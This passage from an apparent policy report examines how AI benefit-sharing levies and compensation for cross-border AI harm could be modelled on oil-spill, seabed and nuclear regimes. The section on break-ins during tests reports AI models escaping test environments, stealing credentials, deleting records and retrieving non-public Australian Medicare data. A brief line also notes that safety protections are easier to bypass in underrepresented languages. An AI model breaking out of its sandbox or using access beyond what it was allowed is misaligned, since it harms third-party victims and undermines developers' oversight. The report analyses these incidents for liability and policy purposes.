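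On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris across an area about the size of Greece. Nobody was hurt. Finding and removing the pieces cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed just over C$6 million, leaving out costs such as the regular pay of its soldiers.

The two governments settled in April 1981 for C$3 million, half of Canada's claim and about a fifth of the cleanup cost. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. It could have argued that the treaty covers injury and damage to property but not the cost of cleaning up empty land. The case is the only formal claim made under the convention so far, and it shows that a strict rule is worth little when the parties must bargain over the result. Even so, Canada got its money in just over three years, which probably would have been harder without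 the treaty.

### When a careful sponsor owes nothing

A seabed mining contractor must pay for damage from its wrongful acts, but it used to be unclear how much the state sponsoring it might owe. In 2010 Nauru told the ISA that it could not afford to sponsor a company if it might have to cover a serious accident. The ISA asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to clarify the law, and in 2011 the Chamber advised that sponsors need only make a real effort to ensure that contractors follow the rules.

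The Chamber accepted that if a mine causes damage the contractor cannot pay for, and the sponsoring state has done its duty, nobody has to pay for the rest. The judges declined to make such sponsors pay and suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund. They could hardly have made sponsors pay without driving small states out of sponsorship, but the decision benefits a parent company that puts its contract in a subsidiary with few assets.

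The draft mining rules now include an Environmental Compensation Fund to close this gap. Wang, Wang and Pan (2025), in *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, compared the 2025 draft with an earlier one. The ISA would have to write the fund's rules before it approves the first mine. The fund would be a "last resort", paying for harm that the mining plan did not foresee or that resulted from a breach of its conditions. Contractors would pay in before they start, and sponsoring states and donors could also contribute.

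Nobody has settled how much contractors would pay. Some delegates thought a proposed 1 per cent levy was too low. If that meant 1 per cent of the metal's value, the mine in the earlier example, which produces metal worth $1.5 billion a year, would pay $15 million a year. The damage from one bad accident in an early year could be many times that. The oil funds avoid this problem by collecting most of their money from hundreds of companies after a spill, whereas the seabed fund would have only a few contributors at first and would need the money in advance.

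Wang and colleagues also point out that the draft does not clearly define who can claim. Few people would lose income if a sediment plume smothered animals five kilometres down. The damage might also appear only years later, when its cause would be very hard to prove. Wang and colleagues recommend ranking possible claimants and limiting the fund to harm that nobody else can be made to repair.

### Modified crops

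Governments adopted a looser form of liability for living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered crops, in a supplementary protocol agreed in Nagoya in October 2010. Many importing countries wanted an international right to sue, with strict liability, but exporting countries opposed it.

The final text requires governments to make the responsible company repair damage to biodiversity, or to do so themselves and recover the cost. It leaves the rules for lawsuits to each country. It does not create a fund, cap liability or require insurance. The protocol entered into force in March 2018, more than seven years after it was adopted, and no cross-border claim under it is publicly known.

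This could mean that the crops have done little damage of the kind the protocol covers. The largest known losses they have caused have been commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in American supplies, and several countries restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American farmers up to $750 million. Those farmers could use American courts. The protocol would not have helped foreign growers with the same losses, because it covers harm to biodiversity and not lost sales.

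### What made oil different

In the 1970s, oil tankers had nearly eighty spills of more than seven tonnes a year, so insurers could estimate what it would cost to cover a ship, and any coastal government could imagine a spill on its own coast. The treaties on nuclear accidents use much the same legal design as the oil conventions, with strict liability on the operator, compulsory insurance and usually a cap on liability. But reactors very rarely damage other countries. When the Chernobyl accident did so in 1986, the Soviet Union had joined none of those treaties, and no government filed a formal claim against it.

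The cause of an oil spill is also easy to identify, because a grounded tanker is an obvious source and chemists can match oil on a beach to a ship's cargo. A tonne of carbon dioxide can't be traced to its source this way, and a harm involving an AI model may not be traceable either.

The cap made the sums insurable. Most tankers belong to mutual insurance clubs, in which shipowners cover one another and the clubs share the largest claims among themselves. The clubs could promise up to 89.77 million SDR for each spill, but not an unlimited amount. Because of the cap, the scheme left 85 per cent of the *Prestige* losses unpaid.

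Shipowners and oil companies also wanted the treaties out of self-interest, which gave governments an industry to work with. After the *Torrey Canyon*, they feared that each coastal state would write its own law, perhaps with no cap on liability. Tanker owners set up a voluntary compensation scheme in 1969 and oil companies added another in 1971, and both ran until 1997. Later, oil companies complained that they were paying for most spills from small tankers. Owners agreed to reimburse the Fund for these up to a total of 20 million SDR, which helped them avoid a renegotiation of the treaties.

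Chemical shipping suggests that these conditions are not enough. Ships carrying chemicals often have the same insurers as oil tankers, and chemical spills have visible causes. Yet the treaty on hazardous cargoes that governments adopted in 1996 and revised in 2010 is still not in force. The Funds' director expects it to take effect in 2027. One obstacle has been working out who must pay, because thousands of substances go to importers of every size, while most crude oil arrives at a few hundred terminals where somebody already measures it.

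The oil regime also copes unusually well with countries that stay out. The United States is only an observer. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed its own law, with higher limits and a fund financed by a tax on oil, and left individual states free to go further. China has a domestic fund, and only Hong Kong is in the 1992 Fund. Neither absence weakens a Korean oyster farmer's claim, since any tanker that enters a Korean port needs insurance and the levy is paid by companies that import oil into Korea and the other member states.

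## Designing a levy on frontier AI gains

The oil spill compensation funds bill refiners mostly after a spill, based on the tonnes of oil received, which the refiners already know. A levy on frontier AI gains would charge companies that may have harmed nobody, for gains that are hard to locate and that some of them have yet to make. No government or fund collects such a levy today, though researchers and UN officials have proposed several.

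Dennis and colleagues identify three ways to share AI's gains. Companies and their home states could share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods. They could also widen access to finished systems, or hand over part of the financial proceeds. Only the third way needs a levy base, but someone also has to fund free computing power and cheap access.

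The table applies the six questions to three proposals for raising money.

| | Windfall Clause | Token tax | Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | AI companies that sign a pledge | AI companies, and probably their customers | Governments, charities and technology companies |
| On what base? | Profit | The price of AI use | None for governments; the value of transactions for companies |
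| What triggers payment? | Profit above a very high threshold | A sale to a final user | Nothing, since donors choose when to give |
| Who receives? | People or projects chosen by a trust or similar body | The country where the user is | Countries with the least AI capacity |
| Who decides? | The trust | That country's government | A committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients |
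| What if someone refuses? | Nothing, unless they signed a binding pledge | Ordinary tax penalties | Nothing |

### A promise made before the profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise, before it became extremely rich, to donate a meaningful part of any profit above a set threshold. According to Dennis and colleagues, the threshold could be a tangible fraction of world output.

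Suppose a company promised 20 per cent of any annual profit above a threshold of 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $1.5 trillion, it would owe $60 billion, about seventy times what governments have pledged to the loss and damage fund. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1.1 trillion, and no company has come close to earning either amount.

The high threshold makes the promise easy to make, because shareholders give up money they will probably never see and the company gets some good publicity. Settling the matter before there is any money to divide also helps, as it did with the seabed. Keeping the promise could be harder. Dennis and colleagues point out that directors usually have a duty to their shareholders, and that giving away very large sums could conflict with it. They suggest making the promise legally binding from the start.

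OpenAI tried something similar by capping the returns its investors could earn and promising everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025, with investors eager to buy in, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company's shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The non-profit may be better off, since it might never have received any money under the cap. But the change also shows that a company can renegotiate its own promise when large sums are at stake. The non-profit's directors decide how to spend its wealth, and no foreign government has a claim to any of it.

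### A tax on each use

A token tax would raise revenue immediately. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to what an AI company charges for tokens. At 10 per cent, a $1 charge would raise 10 cents for the government of the country where the customer is. Only companies above a revenue threshold would owe the tax, and only on sales to final users. Cloud companies, which run most AI models on their computers, would check the numbers.

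The checks have three stages. The cloud company first tries to verify the token count from its own logs. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, partly because models produce reasoning tokens that customers never see. A table in the same paper nevertheless rates the tax as highly auditable.

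Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. A tax that takes a percentage of the bill is a sales tax, which a tax office can collect from invoices without counting tokens. Token counts matter if the government charges a fixed amount per token or wants to know how much use a flat monthly subscription covers.

The exemption for business customers is a bigger problem for the paper's argument. Irwin and colleagues want the tax partly because governments tax workers more heavily than machines, which encourages companies to replace people. But a bank that replaces its call centre with a chatbot is a business customer, so it would pay no tax. Economists have a good reason for such exemptions, since taxing what businesses buy from one another distorts production. A tax that follows this principle, though, can do little to discourage automation.

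The tax has a more basic limit as a way of sharing gains between countries, because it would give each country no share of what the industry earns elsewhere. Suppose Kenyans spend $20 million a year on AI subscriptions and Germans spend $2 billion. A 10 per cent tax would bring Kenya $2 million and Germany $200 million. If the companies raised their prices to cover the tax, Kenyans would pay the $2 million themselves. The revenue would still be worth having, since Kenya might otherwise collect none from this foreign industry.

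### What to charge, and what it would raise

News reports in late 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year and said it was running at a loss. The table shows what a company in that position would pay under five possible levy bases. The token row assumes that half of its revenue comes from consumers. The compute row uses the cost of one large training run. Dennis and colleagues, citing a forecast, expect that cost to reach $1 billion by 2027.

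| Base | Charge | Payment | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1% | Nothing | Report the profit in a low-tax country |
| Revenue | 0.1% | $50m | Include AI free in another product |
| Revenue | 2% | $1bn | The same |
| Tokens | 10% of consumers' bills | $2.5bn | Run a downloaded model privately |
| Compute | 1% of a $1bn training run | $10m | Train in another country |
| Equity | 1% of the shares | Nothing until the company pays dividends or the holder sells | Issue new shares to others |

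A levy on profit has the least effect on prices, because the price that earns a company the most before the levy also leaves it the most afterward. It is also due only once there is a gain to share. But AI companies can put off making a profit for years by spending everything they earn on the next model, even while their value rises sharply. They can also move profits abroad, because an AI model is an intangible asset that a company can assign to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the company's other subsidiaries for using it.

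Revenue is easier to check, since auditors already verify it and a company has little reason to hide sales from its investors. The drawback is that companies owe the levy even when they are losing money. A 2 per cent royalty would add about 40 cents a month to a $20 subscription if the company passed all of it on, or $1 billion a year to its losses if it absorbed the cost.

Google makes the choice harder because it puts AI into a search engine funded by advertising, and nobody can say how much of that revenue comes from AI. The Cali Fund avoids this problem by basing its charge on the whole company's accounts. Under that rule, Google's parent company, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, would owe about $400 million at 0.1 per cent, eight times as much as OpenAI. Most of that charge would fall on advertising revenue.

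A charge on compute, meaning the computing operations that train or run a model, would be easier to verify than one on tokens, because cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use. Irwin and colleagues object that compute is a poor guide to value. If a company halves the computing operations needed to write the same 1,000 tokens of code, its tax halves, although the code is worth just as much. That is true, but tokens have a similar defect, because a model that reasons at length can use many times more tokens than a quicker model to reach the same answer.

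The remaining option is to own part of the companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund, run by a public body or a group of governments, that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. The fund's value would rise with the companies', and it would not affect their prices. But if the fund pays the market price, the companies share nothing, and the governments are investing their own money, which they could lose. The companies share their gains only if they give the shares away or sell them below the market price, as OpenAI in effect did with its non-profit.

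These calculations cover only developers, who may be the wrong companies to charge first. Chip makers earn large profits from the AI boom while some of their customers lose money. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, made a profit of more than $100 billion in its 2026 financial year. A 1 per cent levy on that profit would raise over $1 billion, but a levy limited to companies that train frontier models would not collect it.

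The Cali rules let a company pay 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue, whichever is lower. An AI levy could instead require the higher amount. OpenAI would currently pay $50 million a year instead of nothing, and Google's parent would pay more than $1 billion instead of $400 million. The payment would start small and grow with profits, without a new agreement on the rate. The drafters of the seabed royalty similarly proposed a low opening rate and a separate claim on profits later.

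### How large the gains would have to be

These sums are small compared with what people hope AI will bring. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, a paper since revised, Nayebi (2025) examines how productive AI would have to become to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, a total of about 11 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP).

In Nayebi's model, machines can do 42 per cent of all tasks, and AI makes them better at those tasks. Operating costs take 60 per cent of the owners' income from this. The government collects a share of the remainder through taxes or public ownership. Nayebi sets that share at 14.5 per cent, the effective rate of US federal corporate tax. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as today's automation. If the government collected a third, the requirement would fall to 3.2 times. Further increases in the government's share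 would reduce the requirement by less and less.

The general point that governments' ability to collect matters as much as AI's ability to produce is sound, but the multiples are wrong. A government that gets 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs receives 5.8 per cent of AI income. To raise 11 per cent of GDP that way, AI income would have to equal about 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because that income is part of GDP. If the government instead got one-third of what is left after costs, AI income would have to be 83 per cent of GDP, leaving little for wages.

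By the same arithmetic, a modest target is more achievable. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. For the United States to raise that from AI at the present rate of collection, AI income would have to reach 12 per cent of GDP, or nearly $4 trillion a year. If the government collected a third, about $1.6 trillion would be enough. For comparison, OpenAI's reported revenue, before costs, is about $50 billion.

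A government that could raise the money might not send it abroad. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries met the 0.7 per cent aid target in 2023.

Countries that buy their AI from abroad have less to tax, even if their people use it heavily. Nayebi suggests that they rely on withholding, taking a percentage of each payment before it leaves the country. For example, a hospital in Ghana that paid an American company for AI services would send part of the payment to Ghana's tax office. A small country could do this, though it would need officials who can recognise such payments, and the seller may raise its price.

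### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI to help countries that have hardly any AI capacity, and governments asked the Secretary-General to propose ways of financing such work. The United Nations published its response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the following July.

The report suggests starting by spending $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years. The money would go first to countries that lack reliable electricity and internet connections, trained staff or usable data, to give each a basic level of skills, computing power and data. Most of these countries are among the 92 that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small island states. Split equally among all 92, $3 billion is about $33 million each. That could train several thousand people and rent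 a useful amount of computing power, but it would pay for only a thirtieth of a $1 billion training run.

Governments and charities would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, the platforms would need to handle $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion. OpenAI would give between $5 million and $25 million on revenue of $50 billion.

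The report compares the AI contribution to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the AI contribution would be voluntary. France, the largest source of the ticket money, made the charge compulsory, so no airline could gain an advantage by declining to collect it. The Cali Fund, which also relies on voluntary contributions from companies, has received almost nothing.

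A more promising model is the vaccine bond. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, which makes the money available at once. In their first five years, the bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The model would suit AI because help in 2028 may be far more useful than help in 2040. But bonds only make the money available sooner, and governments would still have to make binding pledges to provide it.

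The proposal has gained support, but no fund has been created. The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks its milestone as completed, but that milestone was to submit the report. Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund in a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The South Centre, which speaks for developing countries, asked delegates to establish the "proposed" fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), so the fund did not yet exist. The South Centre also wanted governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource.

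The two co-chairs released their summary of the meeting on 8 September. They call sustained investment essential, according to the UN Innovation Network's abstract of the summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

By then the fund will have lost its most prominent advocate, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. In late November, he was asking governments to open talks on a framework for managing AI's risks (allAfrica, 2026). The timing is also poor because the UN's own leader thinks it is close to financial collapse, and rich countries are cutting their aid budgets sharply (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

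The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are already starting a joint AI programme in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The UN report describes a risk that such schemes will overlap and leave some countries out, and it lists 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that the recent announcements might not cover. It also found that several announcements did not identify where the money would come from, which is also true of the report's own fund.

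### Cash, computing power or access

A levy raises cash, which recipients can spend on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. Companies may prefer to give away their own products, such as free accounts, which cost them much less than the list price and bring in new customers.

El Salvador shows that the benefits of such a gift depend on internet access. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), a transcript of a session at the Geneva meeting, Vice President Félix Ulloa said that the government had distributed more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets to students, and that Elon Musk's company xAI was providing a free AI tutor for every public school pupil. But he said that in mountain areas with poor connections, students who could not get online used their laptops to play solitaire.

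Language can be a barrier too. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, according to an international scientific panel set up by the UN. In some of these languages, users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily. The panel found documented benefits from tools built for specific tasks in health and agriculture. For a poor country, a reliable tool for one crop disease in the local language may be worth more than access to the most capable model.

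One problem with training people is that many of them emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. If graduates have no jobs to return to, scholarships can help the rich country that hires them instead.

The forms of help also differ in how much dangerous capability they spread. Internet cables, basic skills training and single-purpose tools such as a farming app add little risk. Access to a powerful model through the company's own servers adds more, but the company can watch for misuse, restrict what customers do and close accounts. Computing power rented through the cloud is similar, because the provider can check whether a customer appears to be training a dangerous model. Chips shipped abroad are harder to supervise. Open models and published training methods are the riskiest to share, because nobody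 can recall them.

Cash doesn't fit neatly into this order. It spreads no capability by itself, but a government could use it to buy chips.

The features that make some kinds of help safer also make them easier to use as a threat. A company or government that can cut off a terrorist group's cloud account can also cut off a ministry's account after an unwelcome vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing. A country takes that risk when it builds its schools or hospitals around donated access. The provider cannot cut off money the country has already received.

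This suggests dividing the help by risk. Donors could give cash, connectivity, training and narrow tools with no conditions beyond ordinary accounting. They could provide powerful models and large amounts of computing power under supervision, with published rules for when a donor may withdraw access. A recipient would then know that it could lose access for training a weapon-design model but not for its foreign policy, assuming the donor kept its word.

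### If markets spread AI anyway

A levy may not be necessary. Chatbots have already spread to most countries, prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen quickly, and open models are not far behind the best. Dennis and colleagues add that most people don't need to build a model to benefit from one, just as most drivers don't need to build a car.

However, they report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of people were online in 2023, and one study of the region found that 47 per cent of urban residents had access but only 12 per cent of rural residents did. Price can also be a barrier for people who are connected. In early 2025 a monthly subscription cost $20 everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as some software and streaming companies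 do, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

Business groups have good reason to praise markets, but they do not claim that markets will be enough. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says that access to technology is not enough without infrastructure, skills and data. The groups may also hope that governments will pay for some of this, since it would bring them customers.

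The evidence supports a narrower objection, that subsidising chatbots for people who already have electricity and a connection and speak a widely used language would mostly waste money. Levy money would do more good on work that companies have much less reason to do, such as laying cable to a poor mountain village or recording a language with 50,000 speakers.

Competition also affects how much a levy on profit can raise. If many companies sell similar models, prices fall and users get most of the gain. Profits are then thin and the levy raises little, which is reasonable if the gains have already spread. If a few companies can keep prices high, their profits grow and so does the levy. Nayebi finds the same relationship and warns against treating it as an argument for monopoly, since a market with few sellers leaves governments and users dependent on them. Unlike a levy on revenue, a levy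 on profit thus adjusts to how widely the market has already spread the gains.

### Whether a levy would slow useful development

Levies can drive companies away or leave them with less to invest. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that inventors and innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes, and that higher taxes reduce patenting. If a levy delayed a malaria drug by a year, poor countries might lose more from the delay than they received in payments.

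A levy's effect depends heavily on its size. A $50 million levy is 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and would hardly affect its plans. A $1 billion royalty would cost about as much as the $1 billion training run in the forecast, and a company that was losing money would have to raise it from investors. The studies of taxes and inventors mostly concern much larger differences, such as those between countries' income tax rates, so they provide little evidence about a charge of 0.1 per cent.

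In choosing what to tax, Irwin and colleagues draw on economic work suggesting that taxes on consumption discourage investment less than taxes on capital. They would phase in their tax only once AI profits became very large. Delay would protect young companies, but an industry that has grown rich without a levy will be better able to resist one.

The Center on International Cooperation noted in September 2026 that researchers and technology executives were disagreeing in public over whether AI development should slow down. Those who favor a slowdown might welcome a heavy levy, but a levy on revenue would be a clumsy way to achieve one because it falls equally on a model that helps design vaccines and one that helps design viruses.

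The clearest harm would be higher prices in poor countries. If companies passed a levy on to all their customers, a student in Malawi would help pay for a fund meant to benefit Malawi. Irwin and colleagues admit that a token tax could push out users who can barely afford AI. Excluding sales in low-income countries from the levy's base would avoid most of this harm and reduce the money raised very little, because those countries account for a tiny part of the companies' revenue.

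## Compensating cross-border harm from AI

Compensation, unlike a levy, requires a loss. To be paid, a victim of cross-border harm from AI needs a known cause, a measurable loss, a payer with enough money, and a court or other body that can force the payer to pay.

The table applies these tests to four kinds of harm that could cross a border.

| | Known cause | Measurable loss | Solvent payer | Forum | What fits best |
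|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model breaks into a foreign firm during a test | Yes, if the company reports it | Mostly | Yes | The developer's home courts | Liability with insurance |
| Criminals use downloadable models in many small attacks | Rarely | Yes, but each loss is small | Rarely | Rarely | Payment without liability |
| Service workers abroad lose jobs to lawful AI use | Only for whole industries | Roughly | Yes, but none with a duty to pay | None | Payment without liability |
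| A catastrophe costs more than any company has | Perhaps | Only in part | No | Perhaps | An industry pool backed by states, for part of the loss |

### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test their models' hacking ability by having them attack imitation targets on computers that are supposed to have no internet access. In 2026 several companies disclosed that models had broken into real organisations during these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three victims of its Claude models. In the most serious case, a model took login details and got into a database. Two of the victims had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, added that a model had deleted records at one company, and said it had notified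 everyone affected.

A Meta model hacked one other company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Anthropic said it was helping victims repair the damage, but none of the three developers is publicly known to have made any payment to victims. Anthropic also withheld its victims' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were foreign.

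In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, an American website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the models had done and to provide $100 million in computing power for the site's users to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The request was not quite a claim for compensation, since Delangue did not tie the sum to his company's losses. He said he had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

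In the clearest cross-border case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. The agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. It later apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The agency's loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing the site, and OpenAI is not known to have covered it.

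Liability works well in these cases. The losses seem modest, and the developers can afford them and were in the best position to prevent them. Anthropic wrote that checking the test computers' internet connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Those precautions are cheap for a company that spends billions on computing.

Victims mostly learned of the break-ins from the companies that caused them. Anthropic found its first three incidents by voluntarily reviewing 141,006 test runs. A company that expects to pay for every break-in it reports has a reason not to look for them. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to report, with a heavier penalty for failing to report a break-in than for causing one. An Australian government review recommended considering mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and the government accepted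 all 18 of its recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### Where a victim could sue now

Suppose an AI model being tested in California wrecks a Greek ferry company's booking system, costing the company €400,000 in repairs and lost ticket sales. A Greek court would probably hear the case because the damage happened in Greece. But most of the developer's assets would be in the United States, which has signed but not ratified the main treaty on enforcing foreign judgments. The ferry company would have to ask an American court to enforce the Greek judgment, and the developer could contest that.

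The ferry company could instead sue in California, where it would most likely have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. A recent California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops a developer from blaming the AI, but the developer can still argue that it took reasonable care. American courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and most of the €400,000 would fall into that category.

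The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims of hacking to sue, including some whose computers are abroad. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, argues that a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could be liable for recklessness. But the provision the firm cites covers reckless damage only after an intentional break-in, and no court has decided whose intention counts when the intruder is a program. Anthropic's September assessment found its models "reckless" in the everyday sense, but a court would ask whether the people who ran the test were reckless.

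Two lawsuits filed in California in November concern these incidents, and neither is designed to pay victims abroad. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging at least 80 undisclosed incidents. The state can collect up to $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law, so 80 incidents would bring in at most $200,000 at one violation each, and the money would go to public funds. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), several non-profits seek a court order against five AI companies but no damages.

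European law would not help the ferry company either. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Governments and industry disagreed about whether it was needed, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

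The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either point once the victim has shown that it is likely. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. These rules could help a patient in Athens who was harmed because an American medical app recommended the wrong dose. But only individuals can claim, and the rules don't cover a model that the developer is still testing, because it isn't on the market.

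The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states concerned mainly with human rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Governments that join must provide effective remedies when AI violates human rights. The convention focuses on governments' own use of AI and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It has no rules on how much a victim receives or who pays.

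The Greek government could take up the matter with the United States, as the United States did with Canada over the Trail smelter. But under the no-harm rule it would have to show that the United States failed to take reasonable care. It would have some evidence in a letter in which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) urged Washington to set federal rules for testing and containing frontier models before something worse happened. Governments also disagree about whether the duty of care applies to computer attacks, and Britain doubts that it is yet binding law. The UN's International Law Commission adopted principles in 2006 that call for prompt compensation, backed by insurance and industry funds, but they cover only hazardous activities whose physical consequences cause harm.

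In *International Cybertorts* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for significant cross-border cyber harm even if they had broken no rule. This would give the ferry company's government a much simpler claim. It would also make governments liable for companies they barely supervise, which few are likely to accept, even for €400,000 in ferry repairs.

### Strict liability and insurance

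Many proposals would make AI developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for such a law for high-risk AI systems, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that American courts could treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who use explosives already fall under this category and must pay for accidents however careful they were. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, so that developers cannot take risks they could never pay for.

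For break-ins during tests, strict liability would remove the argument over precautions. Naming one party to pay would also help, as the oil treaties do with the tanker's owner. Meta blamed its incident on a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company that Anthropic and Google also used. A victim should not have to work out whether the developer or the testing company left the connection open. The victim could claim from the developer, which could then recover the money from Irregular.

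Agents that customers use raise the same problem with more potential defendants. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him or her a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The company that made the model, the one that built the agent, the cloud provider and the user might all share the blame. The developer is the easiest to insure, but a rule that always held it liable would give the others little reason to take care.

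Nobody can explain exactly why a model did what it did, but this is a smaller obstacle to proving cause than critics suggest. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's software. Similarly, a computer break-in leaves logs that a court could use as evidence. Proof of cause becomes a serious obstacle when a criminal, a customer's own mistake or several models are also involved.

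Compulsory insurance should be affordable at this scale. If a developer bought $500 million of cover and insurers expected to pay out the full amount once in 200 years, the average cost would be $2.5 million a year. Insurers would charge more because they have few past claims to learn from, but even $25 million a year is small compared with the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Insurers have nevertheless been cautious. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. The next month the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake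 that led to thousands of losses at once. Insurers can cover ordinary risks such as fire because few customers suffer losses at the same time. If thousands of companies use the same model, a fault in it could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

The objection about open models is harder to answer. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer watch for misuse or correct faults, so an insurer cannot limit the risk. A university in Nairobi that wanted to publish a small translation model might be unable to get insurance at any price. Open models also help victims. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the company used a downloadable model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to review more than 17,000 actions.

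The new European product liability rules offer a possible compromise. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects. A university that released a translation model this way would owe nothing, while a hospital supplier that built the model into its equipment would need insurance. This leaves a gap when someone uses a very capable open model for crime. A narrower rule could fill it by making developers liable if they publish a model after tests show that it is dangerous.

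### Many small attacks

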